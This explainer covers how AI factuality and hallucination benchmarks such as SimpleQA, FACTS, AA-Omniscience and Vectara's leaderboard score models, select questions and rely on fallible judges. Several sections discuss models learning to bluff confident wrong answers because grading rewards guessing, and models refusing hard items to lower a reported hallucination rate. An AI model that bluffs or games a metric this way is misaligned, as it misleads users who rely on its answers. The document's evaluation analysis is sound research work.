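### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021. Its 817 questions test for popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned people's false beliefs more thoroughly. "I have no comment" counted as truthful, so a model could score 100% by giving that answer to every question. The benchmark therefore scores how informative the answers are separately.

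SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 questions about obscure facts. Its grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly without consulting outside sources.

With web search, models can answer nearly all of the test's questions correctly, and GPT-5 scored 95.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions or reference answers were faulty, so the highest meaningful score is around 97%. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists 97.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, also with search, and an average of 37.8% for all 44 models on its list. Such lists combine results from two different tasks, since models without search have to recall facts that the others can look up. Among scores near 97%, a difference of a point or two may come from errors in the test.

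### How the choice of questions affects scores

A benchmark can't distinguish between models if they all pass it, so its makers remove easy questions. Which questions count as easy depends on the models used to filter them. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a set of 1,000 questions that Google made from SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. The original questions had to be hard for GPT-4, and a later, partial filter favoured those that were also hard for newer models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

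Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a stricter filter. Their benchmark FACTS Parametric has 2,104 closed-book questions, which they selected in four steps:

1. Collect questions that reflect the interests of many users, and keep those on the less common topics.
2. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them with web search, and keep only questions where a Wikipedia page in the results supports its answer.
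3. Put the questions to five open-weight models without search, and keep only those that all five get wrong.
4. Have three people check each remaining question and answer, then correct or discard the faulty ones.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of these questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. Five other models had already answered every question in the set incorrectly, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it gets nearly half of users' factual questions wrong. Those five models would score close to zero on this test, however much they know about other subjects.

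The selection of questions may favour Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the draft answers and also grades the replies, and the two top scorers are Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cheng and colleagues found that a panel of models from three companies gave the same rankings as the Gemini grader, but this doesn't test the effect of step 2, which removes questions that Gemini could not answer from Wikipedia. If there is an advantage, it doesn't extend to the whole Gemini family, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 30.6%.

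The third benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An agent based on GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough. They acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit the GPT-5 family.

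In October 2026, version 1.1 replaced this set with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, although they haven't become worse.

Another problem is that a model may see published questions in training. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. FACTS Parametric keeps half of its questions private, and AA-Omniscience keeps most of its questions private. When version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience came out, 86 models scored almost the same on its public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so there was little sign of leakage.

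### Questions that need a search

FACTS Search, from the same group as FACTS Parametric, has 1,884 questions that are hard to answer from memory. Many require two steps. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse instead of naming John Lennon. All models use the same search engine, so differences between search engines don't affect the comparison.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% with an average of 3.4 searches per question, and GPT-5 scored 77.7% with 4.3. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, but a model that has memorized more facts may still be able to answer some of the rest without it.

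The judge receives the question, the model's response and the reference answer. It doesn't check whether the pages the model found support the response. A model could therefore answer from memory after a failed search, or find the answer on one page and cite another, and still get full marks. The same limitation applies to GPT-5's 95.1% on SimpleQA. A high score shows that a model with search usually gives the right short answer, but not that readers can verify that answer from the citation.

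### Accuracy and abstention

Two models can change places depending on how a benchmark treats abstention. These are the results for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on FACTS Parametric:

| | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions (accuracy) | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| Declined | 1.9% | 13.3% |
| Attempted but not marked correct | 41.1% | 31.0% |
| Correct, out of attempted questions | 58.2% | 64.3% |
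| F1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

o3 has the higher accuracy. GPT-5 does better on the questions it attempts, because it answered 86.7% of them and got 55.7% right, and 55.7 divided by 86.7 is about 64%. Compared with o3, it gave 1.3 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and about 10 fewer wrong ones. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does even 13% as much harm as a correct answer does good.

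Accuracy on attempted questions can't be the only measure either, since a model could score 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and got 49.6% of its attempts right, slightly better than GPT-5.1 at 48.7%. But it answered only 16.0% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.1. F1 combines the two kinds of accuracy as it combines a detector's precision and recall, and it gives GPT-5 mini a much lower score, 24.2 compared with 45.8 for GPT-5.1.

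### Two routes to the same net score

AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Its grader uses four categories. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in these four categories, the two main measures are:

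net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did *not* answer correctly. A hallucination here is a false answer, and the rate describes how a model behaves when it doesn't have the right answer.

In November 2026, two models with very different habits had almost equal net scores on version 1.1. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70.0%, while Gemini 4 Argon had 48.3% and 4.3%. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

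| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 684 | 483 |
| Not correct | 316 | 517 |
| Of these, wrong | 221 (70.0%) | 22 (4.3%) |
| Of these, partially correct or declined | 95 | 495 |
| Correct minus wrong | 463 | 461 |
| **Net score** | **46.3** | **46.1** |

Fable 5.1 gives about 200 more correct answers and about 200 more wrong answers than Argon. Argon is probably safer for someone who can't check each answer, though others may prefer Fable 5.1.

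The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of its answers are false. Leaving out partially correct answers, about 24% of the answers Fable 5.1 gave were wrong, compared with 4% for Argon. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, mistakenly defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total. Under the correct definition, the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46% of questions, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting this from 54% gives the model's published net score of 13, allowing for rounding.

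The rate can also rise without any new errors. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 10 of the questions it now declines. It would still give 221 wrong answers, but out of 306 questions instead of 316, and its rate would rise from 70.0% to 72.3%.

A model can also have a low rate without knowing much, since a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Argon and another Gemini 4 model with the lowest rates, both about 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The first version of the benchmark listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B as the lowest, at 1%.

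Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead on version 1.1, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is 12 of every 21 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. It still often guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but there are fewer questions it doesn't know. The listing is labelled "Default Fallback", which means that another model may answer some questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions for the earlier Claude Fable 5.

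The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinations (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. Out of a possible 15 points, Fable 5.1 would earn 8.3 and Argon 9.6, a clear lead for Argon even though the same answers give the two models a tie on the net score. A model that declined every question would earn 5 points.

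### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace false answers to two stages of training. The first is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to imitate a large amount of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. They prove that, apart from some correction terms, a model's error rate after pretraining is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether statements are valid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

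This doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because later training can teach a model to say "I don't know". In a talk, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala said that this training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

The second part of the argument explains why it hasn't done so. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model therefore scores best by always answering, however low its confidence. If two models have learned the same facts, the one that guesses will outscore the one that abstains, so developers who want a high ranking have a reason to prefer the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave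 no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

They propose adding a *confidence target* to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but this is a misprint.)

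If *q* is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right that Hunt led the Everest expedition. With a penalty of 3, answering would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, so the model should decline. With a 75% chance the expected score is exactly 0, and with an 80% chance it is 0.2.

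AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for a wrong answer. This matches a confidence target of 50%, since *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1 when *t* = 0.5. A model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, so it should answer the question about Hunt, which gives it an expected 0.4 points.

The other measures have break-even points too. F1 equals 2*C*/(1 + *A*), where *C* is the share of all questions that the model gets right and *A* is the share that it attempts. One more answer raises F1 on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For GPT-5 on FACTS Parametric, the break-even points are:

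| Measure | An extra answer helps if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% |
| F1 | 30% |
| Net score (*t* = 0.5) | 50% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 64% |
| Confidence target of *t* = 0.75 | 75% |

The net score stays the same when correct and wrong answers increase equally, as happened between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. From these figures, the shares of correct and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed at 43.4. The effect was the same as if the new model had answered a few more questions and got half of them right. Anthropic describes a similar change in Mythos 5.1, which abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

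### Objections to the grading argument

**The penalty is arbitrary.** No single penalty suits both pub quiz questions and questions about drug doses, and the choice can decide which model scores higher. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5.1's score in the November comparison would fall from 46.3 to about 2, while Argon's would fall only from 46.1 to about 42.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the threshold may be arbitrary, but argue that this matters less if the instructions state it. A good model could then answer more freely at *t* = 0.5 and more cautiously at *t* = 0.9, and might come first at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, models can't adjust their caution to match it. Jackson and colleagues tell models in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't state the penalty. Rescoring Fable 5.1's answers with a penalty of 3 is therefore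 a little unfair, since the model might have declined more often if the prompt had stated that penalty.

**Benchmarks may not be the main cause of bluffing.** The proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker and doesn't measure how much benchmarks influence training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another cause: human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to train models, so models could learn to bluff even if every benchmark rewarded abstention.

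Models also differ more than a shared incentive would suggest. When Epoch AI gave models the SimpleQA Verified questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Their developers faced the same accuracy-based leaderboards, so other training choices must matter a great deal, though the incentive may still push models in the direction that Kalai and colleagues describe.

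**Accuracy is a fairer measure of knowledge when every model guesses.** If one model declines most questions and another guesses, their accuracies don't show which knows more. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has therefore asked every model to guess, using a prompt that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

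This fits the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, which includes a target of *t* = 0 with an instruction to make a best guess, though it may look like the practice they criticise. The models are given the rules, and the score measures recall unaffected by caution. A separate test has to measure how a model behaves when a user needs it to admit ignorance.

**A penalty for wrong answers encourages models to say nothing.** Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of 36 in their first results. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. GPT-5 got 39% right, more than Claude's 36%, but its hallucination rate of 81% gave it a net score of about −10.

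Better models have weakened this objection. On the same version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded a best net score of 33 by April 2026, and the best score later rose to 44, so a model that declines every question no longer ranks well. Much of the improvement came from greater knowledge, since the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 67%. But how often models abstain can also change quickly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's hallucination rate was 88% on version 1, and Gemini 4 Argon's is about 4% on version 1.1. The new questions can hardly explain so large a drop, though it isn't known whether Google was responding to benchmarks of this kind.

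A model that can look up a fact has less need to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess when the search fails. Models with search still differed in how readily they guessed. On FACTS Search, GPT-4.1 declined only 3.7% of the questions and got 67.1% of its attempts right, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined 22.2% and got 89.7% right.

**Right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories.** A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include a sample reply to the effect that the model doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, and the reply would help a reader who can look up both names, but it counts as not attempted and scores zero. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false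 trichotomy" and defend it as an improvement on grading answers only as right or wrong.

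## Benchmarks that supply a document

Some benchmarks put a document in the prompt and tell the model to use nothing else. A lawyer asking about a contract, for example, wants an answer based on that contract, not on what the model remembers about contracts in general. These benchmarks measure grounding, so a model passes if it repeats the wrong height from the Everest sources and fails if it adds the true detail about Hillary's bees, which isn't in them.

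The responses are often several paragraphs long, so a grader can't simply match them to a reference answer. Annotators marked every response in RAGTruth by hand, but leaderboard maintainers have to score each new model soon after its release, so they use automatic judges, whose mistakes affect the scores.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 1,719 prompts. Each prompt contains a document from the web, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. In one prompt, the document is an article about robots that wash skyscraper windows, and the user asks how the robots work and what they mean for current window washers. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. The prompt writers avoided requests that need creativity, mathematics or specialist knowledge, so a failure should reflect poor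 use of the document. Half of the prompts are private. Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, keeps them and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

An LLM judge reads the document, the request and the response. Two of the original judges are instructed to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of evidence, and to quote the supporting passage for each supported sentence. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. This resembles the strict rule of Rashkin and colleagues, and it puts long responses at a disadvantage because they have more claims that could fail.

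Under this rule, a model could get a very high score by always giving vague answers, because they contain few claims that could be wrong. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This reply is supported by the document but doesn't answer the question. The judges therefore also decide whether each response addresses the request, and they fail an evasive response even if it is fully grounded.

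In the first version of the benchmark, this second rule lowered models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The effect was small partly because the panel disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed. In a separate test on 450 labelled responses, GPT-4o, one of the judges, appears to have recognised only 19% of the evasive ones, and the panel can't disqualify more than that without its agreement.

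### The judges' errors

Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts for version 2, which came out in December 2025, but changed the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the judges' instructions changed slightly. To choose the new judges, Cheng and colleagues compared several models with human ratings of 320 responses, of which 252 were grounded and 68 were not. The counts in this table follow from the percentages they published:

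| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions (chosen) | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5, new instructions (chosen) | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5, old instructions | 19 | 18 | 79.1% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | 10 | 3 | 80.9% | 56.9% |
| Passing every response | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 44.1% |

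A judge that passed every response would be right 78.8% of the time, more often than either of the chosen judges, but it would never find an error. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy in the comparison, yet it passed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Cheng and colleagues therefore selected judges by macro-F1, because a judge can't score well on it by ignoring the rarer label.

The chosen judges still make many mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 wrongly failed more than a quarter of the grounded ones. With the new version of the instructions, GPT-5 caught 46 ungrounded responses, up from 19 with the old version, but it also wrongly failed nearly four times as many grounded ones.

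A model's score, before any disqualifications, is the average of the two judges' pass rates. Suppose every response from a model is grounded. At these error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass 83.3% of them and GPT-5 would pass 72.6%, so the model would score 78.0%. If none of its responses were grounded, the judges would still pass 51.5% and 32.4%, for a score of 41.9%. In general, if *g* is the share of responses that are really grounded:

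expected score = 78.0% × *g* + 41.9% × (1 − *g*)

Two models whose true rates differ by 10 points would differ by only 3.6 points on the leaderboard.

If the formula is right, the best models are already near the ceiling of 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the results that Cheng and colleagues published, with 74.2%. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. The ceiling is estimated from only 252 responses and could be four or five points higher or lower. Even so, a score of 76% doesn't mean that 24% of the model's responses contained an unsupported claim.

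The formula fails for some weaker models. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4 mini scored 29.3%, both below the 41.9% that the formula gives a model with no grounded responses. Disqualified responses may account for part of this. The judges' error rates probably also vary from model to model, since a response with ten unsupported claims is easier to catch than one with a single wrong date. You therefore can't use the formula to work out how often a particular model's responses are really grounded.

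Judges may also favour models from their own company. Jacovi and colleagues found that the original judges rated their own responses about 3% higher on average, which is why the benchmark uses more than one judge. Version 2 has no judge from Anthropic, and models from Google and OpenAI took the top four places, ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus at 62.1%. But OpenAI's o3 and o4 mini came last, so having a judge from the same company does not guarantee a good score.

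### The same prompts under old and new judges

LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a score of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first version of the benchmark. This score probably comes from the official leaderboard, since Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) takes its FACTS Grounding results from Kaggle. Under the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%. The preview and the later model may differ a little, but the change of judges can explain most of the 13.6-point drop.

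The evidence comes from the same 320 responses, on which Cheng and colleagues also tried the three old judges with the old instructions. Averaging over each panel gives:

| | Responses passed | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 78.8% | – | – |
| Version 1 judges | 85.9% | 24% | 11% |
| Version 2 judges | 70.3% | 58% | 22% |

The old panel passed 7 points too many responses and the new panel passes 8 points too few. Changing the judges lowers the pass rate by nearly 16 points without any change in the responses. (The original benchmark gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions from the other two judges, so this may not reproduce the old panel exactly.)

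Neither panel's scores are accurate in absolute terms, but the new panel distinguishes better between models. On these responses, a true difference of 10 points between two models would have appeared as about 1 point under the old judges and 3.6 under the new ones. The old judges had done better when Jacovi and colleagues first tested them, catching 55% of ungrounded responses on average. The later responses may have contained subtler errors. If so, a panel of judges becomes less reliable as the models it grades improve.

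A perfect model would have scored about 89% under the old judges, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost reached the limit. The best score fell from 83.6% at the launch of version 1, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, to 74.2% in the first results for version 2, for a newer and stronger model. Anyone who compared scores across the two versions would wrongly conclude that models had become much worse at using documents.

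### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, runs a leaderboard that tests models on a narrower task, summarising a set of articles using only the information in them. Vectara's own checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

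Vectara's hallucination rate excludes articles that a model refuses to summarise. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing the hard ones, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised. For example, a model that would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but refuses 5 of those 10 would lower its rate from 10% to 5.3%, and would still meet the 95% answer rate that Vectara required for its list of the top 25 models. FACTS Grounding would count all five refusals as failures if its judges recognised them.

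The first edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) used a dataset of 1,000 articles. GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 3.0%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 3.5% and Llama 2 70B 5.1%. As models improved, the rates at the top became similar, and Vectara replaced the dataset in late 2025. The new one has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, including a technical manual on which pins control how a device starts up.

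Hallucination rates on the new articles were much higher. In Vectara's launch results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Hallucinations were more common in summaries of long or complex articles. But Vectara changed the prompt as well as the dataset, so the increase can't be attributed to the articles alone. Several models with high rates are known for strong reasoning. One possible reason for their high rates is that the new prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer", which a model breaks by drawing even a sensible conclusion from the article.

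When hallucinations are rare, a small number of false alarms can distort the reported rate. Suppose a hypothetical model hallucinates in 3% of its summaries, and a hypothetical checker catches 70% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the good summaries. The reported rate would be 2.1% + 2.9% = 5.0%, and more than half of the flagged summaries would be fine. Vectara's announcement doesn't give its checker's error rates on the new articles, so it is hard to judge whether a gap of a point or two between models is real.

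Vectara has a commercial interest in the results because it sells access to HHEM and to a tool for correcting hallucinations. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. That interest doesn't make the rates wrong, but outsiders can't fully check them because the articles are private. DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a guide to the project, says that the leaderboard currently uses HHEM-2.3 and that the version anyone can download, HHEM-2.1-Open, may behave differently.

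### FaithBench and the hard cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on summaries from the old leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Vectara. They ran five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o as a judge, and looked for articles whose summaries the detectors often disagreed about. The benchmark has 75 articles, each with summaries from ten models.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the doubtful passages in each summary and sorted them into three groups:

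- **Unwanted:** the article contradicts the passage, or the passage is an addition that is neither supported nor true.
- **Benign:** the article doesn't support the passage, but general knowledge or common sense does, and a reader would accept it.
- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

Each summary takes the worst label given to any of its passages. Even these annotators agreed no better than chance on some batches in the first round, when they worked alone. After they discussed their differences, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 for telling clean summaries from unwanted hallucinations, and lower when the borderline labels were included.

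The detectors did badly. Counting unwanted and questionable passages as hallucinations, these were some of the balanced accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o, which splits the summary into claims | 62.3% |
| o1-mini as a judge, simple prompt | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o as a judge, simple prompt | 56.2% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge, FACTS Grounding prompt | 52.2% |
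| MiniCheck, three versions | 50.1% to 55.2% |
| Entailment model from the TRUE project | 51.0% |

Most detectors erred mainly by accepting unwanted hallucinations as clean. The longer prompt from FACTS Grounding, which asks for reasoning before the verdict, did worse than a simple prompt with all four OpenAI models tested. Vectara also used HHEM-2.1 as the checker for a later edition of the old leaderboard, according to its *Hallucination Leaderboard*.

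The selection of summaries makes low scores almost unavoidable, so these figures are weak evidence of how well detectors handle ordinary ones. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either two or three of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on it is 60% or 40%. FaithBench does show that none of the other detectors in the comparison could reliably judge the disputed summaries. The ten models still ranked in roughly the same order as on Vectara's leaderboard, so HHEM may rank models reasonably well even though it is unreliable on the hardest individual summaries.

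### Grounding or obedience?

Fan and colleagues, who made HalluHard, object that this type of test also measures instruction-following, because a model passes only if it restricts itself to the supplied text when told to. A model that mentions Hillary's bees from memory has disobeyed the instruction but hasn't made anything up. On this view, a poor score may reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than a tendency to hallucinate.

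Jacovi and colleagues deliberately test for that restriction. They want a model to rely on the document rather than on what it learned in training, even when the two conflict, and they argue that answering new requests about existing documents is an important use of language models. This seems right for the lawyer with the contract. If a model fills a gap with a clause that most such contracts contain, the lawyer may rely on a term that nobody agreed to.

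The objection matters more if many failures are harmless additions, and the labels in FaithBench give a rough idea of how many are. Of its 750 summaries, 575 had at least one marked passage. In 74 of these, every marked passage was benign, so about one failure in eight was a harmless addition. The share was higher for some models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 16 of 62. That model ties for third place if only unwanted hallucinations count, but drops to seventh if benign ones count too.

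At least on these difficult summaries, most failures involved more than adding true information. Some may still have occurred because the model ignored the instruction and relied on its memory, which can be wrong. Harmless additions could make up a larger share of failures in newer models with more knowledge. A benchmark could measure this by checking whether each unsupported claim is true, as Perez did with the answers about neighbourhoods, and reporting true additions separately from false ones.

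## Benchmarks that check long answers against the web

Many requests come with neither a document nor a short reference answer to check the response against. A biography of Edmund Hillary, for example, may contain thirty claims, and nobody has listed in advance which ones are acceptable. Since 2023, researchers have graded such answers by splitting them into claims and looking for evidence on each one. The first benchmarks of this kind measured factuality, since they accepted support from anywhere in an encyclopedia or on the web. Some newer ones test attribution by checking each claim against the work the model cites for it.

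### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. They had models write biographies, then split each biography into short facts and checked them against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT's was 58%. A true fact that Wikipedia leaves out lowers the score. Writing less can raise it, since a biography with a single supported fact scores 100%.

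Wei and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024. Their benchmark, LongFact, asks for detailed answers on 38 topics. Their grader, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), searches Google instead of Wikipedia:

1. An LLM splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, the LLM writes a search query and receives short extracts from the results. It does this five times, and each new query takes the earlier results into account.
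3. The LLM decides whether the extracts support the claim.

Wei and colleagues then score the answer with a measure called F1@K, which also counts how much the answer tells the reader. Let *S* be the number of supported claims, *N* the number of unsupported ones, and *K* the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain:

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

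F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. Here are three invented answers about Everest, scored with two values of *K*:

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@3 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Medium | 9 | 3 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Long | 10 | 10 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

With *K* = 3, the short answer is the best of the three. With *K* = 10 it is the worst, even though the long answer contains ten errors and the short one contains none. Until an answer has *K* supported claims, F1@K equals 2*S* / (*K* + *S* + *N*), so an extra claim raises the score on average if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score, as with F1 on short questions. F1@K removes the reward for saying little, but it can reward guessing, since at *K* = 10 the short answer would gain from any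 further claim with more than a 23% chance of being supported.

Real models show the same trade-off. In results that *HalluLens* quotes, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on LongFact, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%, which implies roughly 39 supported claims per answer. Scores with different values of *K* aren't comparable. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0% at *K* = 64 and 66.4% at *K* = 178. *FactAlign* (2024), a study of how to train models to be more factual, uses *K* = 100. At that value, an answer with 64 supported claims and no errors would score 78%, compared with 100% at *K* = 64 and 53% at *K* = 178.

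*FactAlign* also replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches to save money. The resulting counts per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. Wikipedia evidently covers most of the topics in LongFact's questions.

Long answers also contain sentences that nobody could check. An answer about Everest might add that the view from the summit is worth the effort. If the splitter turns this into a claim, no search will find evidence for it, and it may count as an error. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer published in 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could verify, so it is better suited to answers that mix facts with advice or opinion.

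LongFact, like SimpleQA with search, has since become so easy for the best models that it leaves almost no room to measure further progress. By August 2025, models in the GPT-5 family had an error rate of about 1% on LongFact without web search, according to Fan and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's report. They argue that such benchmarks cover topics that are well documented on the web, and that a harder test needs obscure facts, as well as questions that require combining several sources.

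### HalluHard's questions and judge

They released their own benchmark, HalluHard, in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions in four fields:

- **Law (250).** Most come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and an LLM wrote 50 more from past California bar exams. In one, a mechanic is on trial for assault. A witness will testify that, the night before, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother in a city 1,000 miles away. The user asks whether the testimony is admissible.
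- **Research (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have between 5 and 30 citations and half have more than 1,000.
- **Medicine (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote exam-style questions from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.
- **Coding (200).** These cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of keeping a cluster of computers in step.

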